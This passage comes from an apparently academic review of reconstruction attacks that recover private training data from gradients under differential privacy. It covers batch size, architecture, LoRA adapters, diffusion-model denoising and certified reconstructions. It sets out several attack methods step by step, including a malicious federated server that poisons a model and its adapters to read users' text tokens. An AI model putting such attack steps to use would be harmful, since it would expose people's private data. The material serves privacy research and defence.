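| 64 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.08 |

The noise here has become 256 times as large relative to one record's contribution, which would make larger batches appear to defeat the attack. This benefit disappears if the client clips only the average, because one extreme gradient could then dominate the average at any batch size.

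DP-SGD can use very weak noise, as a test by Feng and colleagues shows. They clipped gradients and added noise at levels from 0.001 to 0.05, and GRAB recovered substantial text at almost all of them. By their calculation, even the strongest noise gave an ε of about 2.4 million, so the test does not show that text can be recovered at an ordinary privacy budget. That noise still reduced the model's correlation with the true labels from 0.77 to 0.25. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to the small gradients of pre-trained language models, which even weak noise can overwhelm. Such a loss is not inevitable, since the chest X-ray classifier in the previous section lost less than one point of AUC at ε = 8.

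### Hiding which steps used the target

When each step uses a random sample, the target is missing from most steps, and the attacker doesn't know which. At a sampling rate of q = 0.02, the target is used in about 20 of 1,000 steps. The full-batch version of Hayes and colleagues' matching attack sums a candidate's scores over all 1,000 steps, which adds noise from every step even though only about 20 contain any signal. If every gradient is clipped, the signal-to-noise ratio is 20/(σ√1000), or 0.63/σ. An attacker who knew which 20 steps included the target could raise it to √20/σ, or 4.5/σ.

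Hayes and colleagues designed a mini-batch version that recovers part of this difference. For each candidate, it adds up only the highest qT scores, here the top 20. This helps because the true candidate's top scores can include steps with real signal, while a wrong candidate's are high only by chance. On handwritten digits, with these values of q and T, it did far better than the old version and came fairly close to the upper bound. It still assumes that the attacker can subtract the gradients of the known records in each batch.

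They also describe a version that makes no hard choice between steps. Write r_t for what remains of the noisy gradient at step t after subtracting the known gradients, and g_t(z) for the clipped gradient that candidate z would have produced. With C = 1, the score of z is

Σ_t log(1 − q + q · exp((‖r_t‖² − ‖r_t − g_t(z)‖²)/(2σ²))).

The exponential measures how much better the remainder fits z's gradient plus noise than noise alone. The weights q and 1 − q reflect how often each case occurs. A step adds much to the score only if it fits z much better than it fits pure noise. Hayes and colleagues describe this score as optimal, and it can also account for candidates that are not equally likely.

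If σ stays fixed, lowering q gives very strong protection. For 100 full-batch steps at σ = 10.8, the chance of picking the target from ten candidates is at most 36%, according to the exact formula in the section on privacy budgets. With the same noise and number of steps but q = 0.01, a standard approximation gives a limit of about 10.2%, barely above the 10% chance from guessing. The privacy budget also becomes far smaller. But few developers would keep so much noise when a lower q lets them meet the original budget with less.

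### The same ε at different sampling rates

In their fixed-budget experiment, Hayes and colleagues did what such a developer would do. They trained a small network on 1,000 handwritten digits for T = 100 steps, with C = 1 and ten candidates, and varied q from 0.01 to 0.99. For each q, they retuned σ so that the whole run satisfied (4, 10⁻⁵)-DP. If ε fully determined the risk of reconstruction, the success rate would have been the same for every q.

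| Sampling rate q | Expected batch size | Expected steps using the target | Upper bound on success | Success of the mini-batch attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 | about 20% | about 15% |
| 0.99 | 990 | 99 | about 35% | about 32% |

Random guessing succeeds 10% of the time, so at the same ε the attack beat guessing by about 5 percentage points at the low sampling rate and 22 at the high one. The attack also did better at the high rate for lists of 2, 10 and 100 candidates and for other values of ε, and the difference was largest at large ε.

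Meeting this budget takes a σ of about 10.8 when every step uses all the data, but only about 0.6 at q = 0.01. The signal-to-noise ratio in a step that includes the target is therefore around 0.09 with full batches and 1.7 at q = 0.01. Each use of the record is much more exposed at the lower sampling rate, and the protection comes from the attacker not knowing which steps used it. Among 100 steps, chance alone will usually produce a score more than two standard deviations above average, which is enough to hide a signal of 1.7. There is also a 37% chance that the target never enters a batch.

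If the attacker at q = 0.01 learned which steps used the target, we estimate that the limit on success would rise from about 20% to about 50%, which is higher than the limit for full-batch training at the same stated ε. A low sampling rate therefore protects a record only if the batches are random and secret. A later section covers training code that does not sample as its privacy analysis assumes.

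The two runs can share an ε and still differ because (ε, δ) is only one point on the curve relating ε to δ. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the budget depends heavily on rare, very revealing outcomes. At q = 0.01, these are mostly runs in which the target entered a batch and the noise happened to reinforce its signal. The developer must add enough noise to cover them, even though a typical run reveals little. With full batches, the leakage is spread more evenly across runs. An attacker choosing from ten candidates benefits from what ordinary runs reveal, and hardly at all from events with probability near one in 100,000.

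The number of steps has a similar effect. *Beyond the Calibration Point* (2024) compares seven CIFAR-10 training runs with the same sampling rate, all calibrated to (8, 10⁻⁵)-DP. Runs with more steps needed a larger σ to meet the budget, and their excess vulnerability relative to a baseline run rose steadily with σ. The risk rose despite the extra noise per step because the attacker saw more steps. A developer could reduce vulnerability below its level at σ = 3.0, the value from an earlier study of private image classifiers, but not while also improving accuracy.

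### Comparing the experiments

The apparent conflict over batch size disappears once we separate the experiments by their noise and by what the attacker can do.

| Experiment | Privacy noise | What the attacker has | Effect of a larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, batch-size test | None | One gradient from an unaltered model | Recovers much less |
| Parampottupadam and colleagues | None | One gradient from an altered model | Recovers slightly less |
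| *Cutting Through Privacy* | None | Gradients from many rounds with an altered model | Needs more rounds, but can still recover everything |
| Hayes and colleagues, without subtraction | Same σ for each ε | All noisy gradients and a list of candidates | Falls to chance |
| Hayes and colleagues, fixed budget | σ retuned to keep ε = 4 | All noisy gradients, a list of candidates and every other record | Succeeds more often |

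Larger batches hindered attackers who could not fully separate the examples in a batch, but they helped the informed adversary. This adversary could already account for the other examples, and a higher sampling rate q removed most of its uncertainty about which training steps used the target example.

For that adversary, the bound depends on q, σ and T, and batch size affects it only through q. A batch of 10 from 1,000 records and a batch of 1,000 from 100,000 records both have q = 0.01, so with the same noise and number of steps they have the same limit on reconstruction. The average gradient is much less noisy with the larger batch, so a developer with more data can improve accuracy without exposing any record further. With a fixed dataset, enlarging the batch at constant σ increases ε. Raising σ can restore the original ε, but in Hayes and colleagues' test this still left the attacker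 about twice as likely to pick out the right record.

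## Model architecture

The bounds on reconstruction depend on the noise multiplier, the number of steps, the sampling rate and the attacker's prior, but not on the network's width, depth or activation functions. They are upper limits for the worst case, in which the target's gradient is as long as clipping permits and points in the most revealing direction. The architecture helps determine how close a real gradient comes to that case, so attacks work much better on some networks than on others.

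Suppose an attacker sees every noisy gradient of a full-batch run and knows that the target is one of two equally likely records. Both records have clipped gradients of length C, with cosine similarity s at every step. The attacker's best chance of naming the right record is

Φ((√T/σ) · √((1 − s)/2)).

The table gives this chance at σ = 1.

| Similarity s of the two gradients | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
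|---|---|---|
| −1 (opposite directions) | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| 0 (right angles) | 76.0% | 98.7% |
| 0.9 | 58.8% | 76.0% |
| 0.99 | 52.8% | 58.8% |

The first row equals the ceiling for two candidates. The other rows fall below it because their networks give the two records similar gradients, which makes the records harder to tell apart. In the extreme case, a developer trains only the last layer, and the frozen layers produce the same features for two different pictures. The two gradients are then identical, so no attack can distinguish the pictures.

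An attack on a particular network can fail because the gradient contains little information about the record, which protects the record against every attack. It can also fail because it does not extract the information that is there, and then the protection lasts only until someone builds a better attack. Most experiments on architecture cannot distinguish between these two causes.

### Width

The prior-aware attack of Hayes and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that model size does not matter for reconstruction. It did almost equally well when they widened a digit classifier's hidden layer from 10 units to 100 and then 1,000. The attack's inner-product score includes only the noise along one candidate's gradient, so extra parameters do not make the score noisier.

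Hayes and colleagues also point out that the attack came close to the bound on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 36.5 million parameters. This is weaker evidence because they trained only the last layer, which by our count has about 6,400 parameters, fewer than the smallest digit network.

An attacker without a list of candidates has a much harder task. In principle, this attacker could score every picture that might be the target. The scores of wrong pictures are mostly noise, and the highest of M independent noise scores typically lies about √(2 log M) standard deviations above the average. The true picture's score lies √T/σ = √(2ρ) standard deviations above the average, so it stands out only once ρ exceeds roughly log M. For a million candidates log M is 13.8, and for all possible small colour pictures it is in the thousands. This threshold depends on the number of possible pictures and, again,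 not on the number of parameters.

Nobody can score that many pictures, so attackers start from a trial picture and adjust it until its gradient fits the observed one. The architecture matters here because the search follows the slope of the mismatch between the two gradients, which depends on how the network's gradient responds to small changes in the picture. If that response is flat in places or jumps abruptly, the search can get stuck even when the noisy gradient contains enough information to identify the target. When there is no noise, a larger network can make the search easier, because each extra parameter adds an equation that the trial picture must satisfy.

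### Activations and released layers

Balle and colleagues varied the architecture in their reconstructor-network attacks on finished models. They trained all the models in the table without differential privacy. The figures are average squared errors, and an attack succeeds if its error is below the nearest-neighbour benchmark.

| Change from the default set-up | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
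| Larger network | Almost no difference | 0.0047 |
| Attacker sees only some layers | 0.0124 | 0.0257 |
| ReLU activations | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Nearest-neighbour benchmark | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |

The larger networks had about ten times as many parameters for MNIST and twice as many for CIFAR-10. The attack required more compute on these networks but was no less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructor had to grow from 226 million parameters to more than 400 million.

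An attacker who saw only some of the layers could still beat the benchmark. On MNIST, the attacker saw only the second layer, which by our count has 110 parameters. The attacker still reconstructed digits of 784 pixels more accurately than the benchmark, presumably because handwritten digits are so predictable. On CIFAR-10, the attacker saw only the convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the picture and hold about 16% of the parameters. Balle and colleagues conclude that no single layer or small group of neurons stores the memorised record. However, the error on CIFAR-10 rose fivefold and the reconstructions only just beat the benchmark, so the layers withheld from the attacker must have contained useful information.

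The attack on CIFAR-10 worked when the models used their default activation function, ELU, but failed when they used a rectified linear unit (ReLU). ReLU outputs zero for any negative input and passes positive inputs through unchanged, while ELU is smoother. With ReLU, more than 60% of the weights received no update from the target record, and Balle and colleagues suspect that the finished model therefore contained less information about it.

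ReLU is not a reliable defence against reconstruction. Hayes and colleagues report that their attacks, which use the gradient trajectory, work equally well with all common activation functions. ReLU can also help an attacker who reads inputs directly off a gradient, because it can switch a unit off for all but one example in a batch.

The reconstructor failed against privately trained models even at large ε, so these results do not show which architectures leak more under differential privacy.

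### A vulnerability score

A developer might hope to predict from the network alone how much its gradients will reveal. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models for Private Image Reconstruction*, propose a score for this purpose, which they call reconstruction vulnerability:

RV = max over x of ‖∇ₓ∇_W F(x; W)‖.

F is the loss, W the weights and x a private image. The inner derivative, ∇_W F, is the gradient that the attacker sees. The outer derivative is a matrix that measures how much that gradient changes when the pixels change slightly, and the norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the score is near zero, very different images produce nearly the same gradient. The full matrix requires a lot of computation for large images, so Huang and colleagues estimate its size along 1,000 random directions and average over 310 images.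 This replaces the maximum in the definition with an average.

One study compared five networks with random, fixed weights on portraits of 256 by 256 pixels. Its two attacks, DPS and DSG, steer an image generator towards pictures whose gradients match the observed gradient. The study reports no added noise for this comparison.

| Network | RV | PSNR, DPS attack | PSNR, DSG attack |
|---|---|---|---|
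| ResNet9 (convolutional, with shortcuts between layers) | 0.05 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Five fully connected layers | 8.7 | 34.3 | 45.1 |
| Two convolutional and two fully connected layers | 18.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| Four fully connected layers | 20.9 | 44.2 | 45.1 |
| Three fully connected layers | 52.7 | 46.2 | 43.4 |

A higher score always went with a better reconstruction under the DPS attack, but under DSG the highest-scoring network ranked only third for reconstruction. If ResNet9 is excluded, the rankings by score and by DSG reconstruction have zero correlation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the relationship is imperfect and suggest that other factors, such as the training data and regularisation, also matter.

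The differences among the fully connected networks are probably weak evidence of differences in leakage. Without noise, an attacker can calculate the input to a fully connected first layer exactly, as the first section explained, so all three gradients contain the whole picture. A PSNR of 34 rather than 46 decibels reflects how well the search went. ResNet9 is therefore the main evidence that the score detects a real difference. Even that result may be partly due to the attack, since Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from a much deeper residual network.

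The theory behind the score is also weaker than the experiment suggests. RV is a factor in an upper bound on the error from an approximation the attack makes. A higher RV allows a larger error, which would suggest worse reconstructions, but the DPS results show the opposite. A simpler argument supports the score better. If small changes in a picture change the gradient a lot, hiding them takes more noise.

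Huang and colleagues compute RV from unclipped gradients, so it may partly measure a difference between networks that clipping removes in private training. Suppose two networks differ only in that one has gradients ten times as long. Its RV is ten times as high, and without clipping, noise of a fixed size hides its inputs less well. But if DP-SGD clips both networks' gradients to length C, the gradients become identical and both networks leak the same amount.

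A version for DP-SGD would use the derivative of the clipped gradient. For one full-batch step, the sum of that derivative's squared entries divided by (σC)² is the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which Guo and colleagues use in their bound. This would combine the network's sensitivity and the noise in a single number, but like that bound, it would apply only to unbiased attacks.

### Uneven protection within a layer

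Even within one network, the same noise can protect some examples much less than others. In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) attacked a client's noisy update and recovered some examples far more clearly than others, even though the client had clipped every gradient to the same length and added the same noise.

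They argue that the difference arises because clipping limits the length of the whole gradient, while the attacker reads the data from the part that belongs to a single neuron. If one neuron has a large gradient and the rest have small ones, the total length can stay below the clipping threshold C. Clipping then changes nothing, and because every coordinate gets the same amount of noise, the input is clearest in the neuron with the large gradient.

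In a layer of 1,000 neurons that all receive the same picture x, the gradient for neuron i's weights is cᵢx, a copy of the picture scaled by cᵢ. If the whole gradient has length C and all the copies are equally strong, each has length C/√1000, or about 0.032C. If a single neuron carries the entire gradient, its copy has length C. The noise has standard deviation σC per coordinate in both cases, so the single neuron's copy has about 32 times the signal-to-noise ratio of each of the 1,000 equal copies.

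The table shows the highest expected correlation for a picture with 1,000 values, calculated with the formula from the section on noise.

| Noise multiplier σ | ρ for one full-batch step | One neuron carries the whole gradient | One of 1,000 equal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 30.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 95.3% | 10.0% |

A neuron can be exposed even if it doesn't carry the whole gradient. If its gradient has length 0.5C and the others have almost none, its signal-to-noise ratio is still about 16 times what it would be if the gradient were split equally among the neurons.

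The privacy guarantee covers all these cases, because no neuron's gradient can be longer than C. The earlier calculations for a single linear unit assumed the worst case. Spreading the gradient evenly also protects less than the last column suggests, because an attacker who knew the relative strength and sign of each copy could combine all 1,000 to get the result in the third column. In practice, the strengths depend on the unknown picture, so the attacker has to estimate them from noisy data, which is hard at σ = 1.

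Boenisch and colleagues also sketch how a malicious server could strengthen the effect, making a few examples almost perfectly recoverable despite the noise. According to the table, this requires a noise multiplier far below 1. Their attack meets this condition by surrounding the target with fake clients, so the server receives the target's update with only the target's own small share of the noise.

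### Low-rank adapters

Developers now often adapt a large pre-trained model by training only a small addition to it. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze each large weight matrix W and add the product BA of two thin matrices, training only A and B. The width of the thin matrices is the rank r. At rank 4, this reduces the trainable parameters for a 768-by-768 matrix from 589,824 to 6,144. In federated learning, clients send only the gradients for A and B, so one might expect less private data to leak.

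Under DP-SGD, adapters do not lower the worst-case risk of reconstruction. A record's adapter gradient can still reach the clipping norm C, and an attacker with the right candidate still faces noise of standard deviation σC along that gradient. Adapters do reduce the total length of the noise, from 768C to about 78C in this example at σ = 1. This may help accuracy, but it does not make the record harder to pick from a list of candidates.

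Adapters make a search without candidates harder. Badiya, Manna and colleagues studied this in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) with vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them together. Each adapter gradient adds up contributions from all the patches, and the part of the model that records each patch's position is normally frozen. Existing attacks therefore often returned pictures that had patches in the wrong places but gradients close to the true ones.

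The server in their attack gets around this by choosing the architecture. It adds a trainable position vector for every patch in each transformer block, which increases computation by only 0.016%, and openly distributes the model to the clients without tampering with the weights. The gradient for a position vector comes from one location in the image, so the attacker can use it to work out where the content belongs. The attacker then adjusts an image generator until its output matches both the adapter and position gradients.

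On single CIFAR-10 pictures, adding the position vectors raised the PSNR of this generator-based attack from 15.77 to 25.91 decibels. At a batch size of 4 it rose from 12.10 to 20.97, which cut the mean squared error by a factor of nearly eight. The gains were smaller at batch sizes of 16 and 32. Lowering the rank gave little protection, as the improvement on single pictures was still 10.67 decibels at rank 16. Two attacks that used no image generator benefited much less from the extra information in the position vectors, and the PSNR of one fell slightly.

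Badiya and colleagues also tested noise and clipping, but not in the form DP-SGD requires. They scored the reconstructions by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. The score was 0.79 without a defence and 0.77 with gradients clipped to length 4. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut the score to 0.31, and noise of 0.1 cut it to 0.03, which defeated the attack. When they combined the two defences, they clipped after adding the noise, so the procedure has no privacy budget.

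If the clients had first clipped their gradients to length 4, noise of 0.01 would correspond to σ = 0.0025 and a privacy budget of ρ = 80,000 for a single gradient, and noise of 0.1 to σ = 0.025 and ρ = 800. The attack partly worked when ρ was well above the picture's d = 3,072 dimensions and failed when it was well below. This rough comparison agrees with the threshold near ρ = d that Cairney-Leeming and colleagues found for a much simpler model. Both budgets give far weaker privacy than a developer would normally choose, so ordinary DP-SGD noise should stop this attack easily.

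A server that does tamper with the weights can read text directly from adapter gradients. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, describe such an attack, in which the server sends clients a poisoned pre-trained model and poisoned adapters. For a sentence of several tokens (words or word fragments), it works as follows:

1. The server gives each position in the sentence a marker, a vector with very large values in two coordinates that no other position uses.
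2. It sets the weights so that each block of the transformer passes the tokens on unchanged, and the last block averages them. The loss then depends on every token.
3. It sets B to zero and chooses A so that each column of B responds to the marker of one position. The gradient for that column is then approximately a known multiple of one token's vector.
4. After receiving the gradient, the server divides by the multiple, subtracts the marker and looks up the token.

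Each adapter matrix B has r columns, so the server can recover at most r tokens from it. Recovery from a single block therefore improved as the rank r rose. But a transformer has many blocks, and the server can assign different positions to each one. By combining several blocks, Sami and colleagues recovered as much text at rank 2 as from one block at rank 16. With four blocks at rank 4, they recovered 16-token sentences almost perfectly from the language model RoBERTa. An earlier attack, DAGER, did much worse once the rank fell below the number of tokens.

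Larger batches reduced recovery, from at least 97.8% of tokens at a batch size of 8 to between 41.6% and 52.2% at 64. The poisoned model performs badly at its supposed task, but the attack needs only one round of training, so a user may notice too late.

These recovery rates are for gradients without noise. The design looks very fragile under DP-SGD because the markers take up most of the length that clipping allows. With the published settings, a marker has a length of about 142, compared with about 0.58 for a word vector in the batch version, where the server also replaces the word vectors with random ones. The part of the gradient that identifies the word therefore makes up only 0.4% of the gradient's length.

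Even if one column carried the entire clipped gradient, the signal-to-noise ratio for the word would be about 0.004/σ. Picking the right word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands requires a ratio of around 4 or 5, so σ would have to be about 0.001 or lower. That corresponds to a ρ of 500,000 or more for a single gradient. A server could try smaller markers, but the attack relies on markers much larger than the word vectors to separate one token from the next.

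## Attackers who use generative models to remove noise

A picture recovered from a private gradient can look like static and still be useful to an attacker. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, whereas DP-SGD's noise is independent in every coordinate, so an attacker who knows what photographs look like can partly separate the picture from the noise. Diffusion models are well suited to this because they learn to remove Gaussian noise, the kind DP-SGD adds. Developers train them by adding varying amounts of noise to pictures and having a network predict the noise. To generate a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, which is called the reverse process.

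### Denoising a private gradient

Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, built a two-stage attack on this idea. The attacker first alters the model so that the gradient is the picture itself, as in the attack by Ziller and colleagues, and receives the shrunken, noisy picture βx + ξ. The second stage removes the noise:

1. Divide by β to undo the shrinking. This enlarges the noise by the same factor. An attacker who doesn't know β can try several values and keep the best result.
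2. Find the step of the diffusion process whose noise level matches that of the picture, or is slightly higher.
3. Rescale the picture to the range the network expects at that step.
4. Run the reverse process from there to the end, without adding fresh randomness.

The noise can be very heavy. One CIFAR-10 picture in the paper has length 27.24, so clipping to C = 1 shrinks it by that factor. At σ = 0.033, scaling the picture back up also scales up the noise, to a standard deviation of about 0.9 per pixel, where black is 0 and white is 1.

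Schwethelm and colleagues tested the attack on 5,000 pictures each from CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ (celebrity portraits) and ImageNet, the last two at 256 by 256 pixels. None of these pictures were in the diffusion models' training data. The values in the table are for C = 1 and a single gradient. The last column applies the exact formula from the section on privacy budgets to a different attacker, who has a list of 256 candidates that includes the target.

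| Noise multiplier σ | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Output of the diffusion model | Highest chance of picking from 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,000 | about 5,400 | Close to the original | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 200 | about 280 | Starts to differ, but keeps traits such as gender and overall colour | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | about 33 | Plausible but unrelated picture | 99.0% |
| 0.33 | 4.5 | about 17 | Plausible but unrelated picture | 63% |

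These transitions occurred at about the same σ for small and large pictures. At σ = 0.05, the noisy version of a 256-by-256 colour picture has a correlation of at most 4.5% with the original, yet the diffusion model still recovered broad traits from it. Attacks without such a prior needed a ρ near the number of colour values, which is 196,608 here (three for each of 65,536 pixels). The diffusion model works at a far lower ρ because it captures how pixels depend on one another, which lowers the effective dimension of the problem.

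Even so, the noise that stops the attack is weak by the usual standards of private training. For the linear model in this attack, averaging the gradients from a full-batch run gives the attacker the equivalent of one gradient with noise multiplier 1/√(2ρ). At ρ = 1.05, which implies (8, 10⁻⁵)-DP, this multiplier is about 0.69, more than three times the level at which the outputs became unrelated to the targets. At σ = 0.2, where the diffusion model returned someone else's face, an attacker choosing among 256 candidates could still pick the right one up to 99% of the time.

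How much the attacker recovers depends on what the diffusion model was trained on. A model trained on CIFAR-10 worked well on images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset. A model trained on ImageNet did worse on celebrity faces and worse still on chest X-rays, where the noise had to be weaker before its outputs resembled the target more than a random X-ray would. It still gave reasonable reconstructions when the noise was weak enough. An attacker interested in X-rays could train on a public collection of them, so the ImageNet result probably understates the risk to X-ray data. Conventional denoising methods, which use only general properties of images, did much worse than the diffusion model at every noise level. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had to estimate the noise level.

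The attack assumes a great deal of access, since the attacker changes the model's architecture and sees individual gradients. In a 2024 version of the paper, Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that simple countermeasures often prevent such changes. They also tried a more realistic case, in which the attacker sees only the sum of the gradients for 64 pictures. The model was a residual network with an added layer that separates the pictures. The diffusion model recovered recognisable features from many of the noisy pictures, but the noise was very weak, at C/σ = 1,000. With C = 1, that means σ = 0.001 and a ρ of 500,000 for one full-batch step. The noise had to be this weak because the gradients of the network's other layers took up much of the length that clipping allows.

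### Generators guided by the gradient

Other attackers use the gradient to steer the generator, without changing the architecture. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Diffusion Model Safe?*, fine-tune a diffusion model separately for each stolen gradient, until it generates a picture whose gradient points in the same direction. Huang and colleagues, whose DPS and DSG attacks appeared in the section on architecture, do not fine-tune the model. At each step of the reverse process, they predict the finished picture, compute its gradient in the attacked model, and shift the picture to bring that gradient closer to the stolen one.

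Meng and colleagues conclude that their attack can make differential privacy ineffective "to some extent". They added Gaussian noise with variances from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹ to the gradients of portraits. At a variance of 10⁻², they could still tell that the target was a smiling man with glasses, although the peak signal-to-noise ratio was 11.7 decibels, down from 20.7 at 10⁻⁴. But they do not report clipping the gradients, so these variances do not correspond to a particular privacy budget.

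Huang and colleagues tested the same noise variances on raw gradients and on gradients rescaled to length 1. The second test has a privacy budget, but their stated ε is too low. They calculate it from a standard formula for Gaussian noise, σ = √(2 log(1.25/δ))/ε, which holds only for ε below 1. The table gives their figures beside the correct ones for a single gradient.

| Variance | σ | ε as stated | Correct ε | PSNR, DPS attack | PSNR, DSG attack |
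|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 484 | about 5,400 | 27.1 | 30.0 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.03 | 153 | about 630 | 24.1 | 26.2 |
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 48 | about 92 | 20.8 | 22.4 |
| 10⁻¹ | 0.32 | 15 | about 18 | 18.6 | 11.6 |

None of these settings gives a meaningful privacy guarantee for a training run. Even the strongest noise gives an ε of about 18 for one gradient, and a hundred full-batch steps at that level would raise ε to about 630. Huang and colleagues report that, with this noise, the DPS pictures bore little resemblance to the originals and kept only a few features, such as golden hair, black glasses and a smile. This is consistent with the information available, since a gradient with ρ = 5 reveals at most 5 nats, or about 7 bits, which could determine a handful of yes-or-no features but not a whole face.

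The scores also overstate how well the attacks would work in practice. Noise in the gradient eventually degrades the picture, so its quality peaks partway through the attack and then declines. Both papers score the picture at its peak, which they find by comparing each picture with the target, and a real attacker could not do that.

A generative model clearly helps the attacker when gradients are noisy. With noise of variance 0.01 on raw gradients, DPS reached 18.4 decibels, against 14.9 for the best earlier attack in the comparison and 6.6 for the original dummy-input attack of Zhu and colleagues. A developer who had tested a defence only against Zhu's attack would have overestimated the defence's strength.

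### What post-processing allows

No denoiser can weaken a differential privacy guarantee, because DP survives any further processing of the output. Let f be the denoiser and S any set of pictures. The denoised picture falls in S exactly when the training output falls in f⁻¹(S), the set of outputs that f turns into pictures in S. The definition of DP covers that set like any other, so

Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

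The argument requires that f depend on the private data only through M's output. A diffusion model trained on public photographs meets this condition, but one that a hospital had trained on the same X-rays without differential privacy would not.

The bounds on reconstruction cover attackers with diffusion models, provided the prior in the bound includes the information in the diffusion model. Suppose an attacker who knows little about faces has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a target closely enough, and a good generative model raises this to one in a thousand. After one full-batch step at σ = 1, the limit on success is 0.009% without the model and 1.8% with it. The noise and the privacy budget are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from κ, the baseline chance of guessing closely enough. For a fixed prior, a better denoiser can bring the attacker closer to the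 limit but not past it.

This explains how Schwethelm and colleagues got a lower error than the minimum that Ziller and colleagues derived. That minimum applies to one attack by someone with no prior knowledge, so a lower error does not contradict DP. Reconstruction robustness allows any prior in principle, but nobody knows how to calculate κ for everything a diffusion model has learned about faces. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore used the version with a list of 256 candidates, which greatly overestimated what their attack could do.

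Developers can also use post-processing. Schwethelm and colleagues suggest denoising the private gradients before updating the model, which could improve its accuracy without weakening the privacy guarantee.

### Plausible but false details

Like the reconstructor network described earlier, a diffusion model returns a realistic picture even when its input contains no information about the target. That picture will usually have a lower error than the noisy input, because almost any photograph is closer to another photograph than static is. An improvement over the noisy input is therefore not evidence of a leak, and the output should instead be compared with pictures generated from the prior alone. Schwethelm and colleagues approximate this baseline with the average similarity between two test pictures, which is how they found that outputs at σ = 0.2 were unrelated to their targets.

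A sharper reconstruction can be less accurate. If the gradient reveals nothing, an attacker minimizes the expected squared error by submitting the blurred average face of the population. A face drawn at random from that population looks far more convincing, but its squared error is on average twice as large.

The attacker has no original for comparison, but can run a randomised version of the reverse process several times and see which features recur. Schwethelm and colleagues ran it five times for each noisy picture and found that the similarity among the outputs was a good estimate of their similarity to the original. In one example, hair colour stayed the same down to C/σ = 20, and gender could be inferred down to C/σ = 5.

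Agreement among outputs can also come from the model's prior. If 90% of the faces a model generates have dark hair, five outputs will all have dark hair 59% of the time, even if the gradient contains no information. The attacker should compare how often a feature appears with and without the gradient, and treat only the difference as evidence.

Attacks on finished models face the same problem without any privacy noise. Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, searched for pictures that, used as training data, would reproduce a given classifier's parameters. They used two small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and changed only the pictures from which the search began:

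| Starting pictures | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Pictures that look like noise |
| The true training pictures | The training pictures, or close likenesses |
| Other CIFAR-10 pictures | Those same other pictures |

In all three cases, the recovered pictures reproduced the parameters closely. Very different training sets can therefore produce nearly the same model, and an attacker who starts from realistic photographs may end with realistic photographs that were not in the training data. An earlier attack had the same weakness. Runkel and colleagues show five of its outputs. Four were among its ten closest matches to real training pictures, while the fifth ranked only 51st but looked just as believable.

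Runkel and colleagues argue that this uncertainty preserves some privacy. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) gives a more general reason for the uncertainty. If a model depends on its training data only through a summary, called a sufficient statistic, no attacker can tell apart two datasets with the same summary. For example, the average height of ten people does not determine any one person's height.

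But this protection depends on what else the attacker knows, so it can't replace noise. Someone who has the average and nine of the heights can calculate the tenth. Balle and colleagues' informed adversary similarly has every training record but one, which is why it could recover the missing record exactly from a linear or logistic regression model.

### Certified reconstructions

Under some conditions, an attacker can prove that a reconstruction is correct without seeing the original. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for tables of numbers, where nobody can judge by eye whether a row is genuine. Its attack builds on the parallel cuts of *Cutting Through Privacy*, in which a malicious server isolates records in the gaps between neighbouring cuts. In the earlier attack, the server could tell when a gap was empty, but not whether an occupied gap held one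 record or several. If it held several, the server recovered a blend of them.

The new attack uses two rounds to check whether each gap holds a single record. The difference between the gradients at neighbouring cuts is a weighted sum of the records in the gap. Before the second round, the server changes the model's final weights at random, which changes the coefficients in that sum, and adds cuts inside the gap. If the gap holds one record x, the server might get 0.2x in the first round and 0.5x in the second, which are multiples of each other. If it holds two, the server might get 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ and then 0.5x₁ + 0.1x₂, which are not. Diana and colleagues prove that, if the records in a gap are linearly independent, such a test identifies isolated records with probability 1. The server can then calculate the record exactly, along with its label.

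On 2,048 records of personal income data, the attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and produced no false ones. The earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even with its main setting chosen using knowledge of the private data. After four rounds, the earlier attack had nearly 1,000 correct records, but also about 430 blends that the attacker could not tell apart from the correct ones.

These certificates require exact gradients from a network whose first layer is fully connected. Diana and colleagues leave tests with privacy mechanisms to future work, but DP-SGD noise would break the current check because empty gaps would no longer give zero and vectors from the same record would no longer align.

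A more tolerant check could not restore the certainty if the client adds the noise before the server sees the gradient. Certifying a record amounts to a membership test, so the limit from the section on privacy budgets applies. An attack that never certifies an absent record can certify a present one with probability at most δ, whatever the value of ε. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) similarly concludes that, under ε-DP, the probability that any reconstructed record was in the training data is bounded, however plausible the record looks.

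## Untrusted servers, missing noise and repeated records

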